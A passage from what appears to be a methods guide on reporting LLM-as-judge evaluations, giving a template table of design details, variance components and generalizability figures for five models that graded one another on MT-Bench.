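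Louis Zhu recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately for each line of a checklist. In his data, five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team can see which lines to rewrite. A team comparing models also needs the same rates for each candidate model.

The template below uses the data from the five models that graded one another on MT-Bench.

| Line to report | Example | Claim it supports |
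|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 models, 5 judges, 80 questions, 10 answers per question; every judge graded every answer, including its own | Which effects the analyst can separate |
| Judge versions and settings | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with MT-Bench's official prompt; add dates, temperatures and failed gradings | Whether later scores are comparable |
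| Components, with 95% intervals | Model 0.435 (0.11 to 4.1), judge 0.339 (0.08 to 3.3), remainder 0.326 (0.18 to 0.76) | How much results depend on the judge |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.87 for five judges from a similar pool, about 0.98 for these five | Whether the order would repeat with those judges |
| Spread of answer quality | Model averages have a standard deviation of 0.71 points, and the top three are within 0.14 | Whether the coefficient applies to models closer in ability |
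| Error rates against gold, for each candidate model | None; the calculation uses only the judges' scores | Whether the order is correct; without this line, only "these judges score Gemini above Qwen" |
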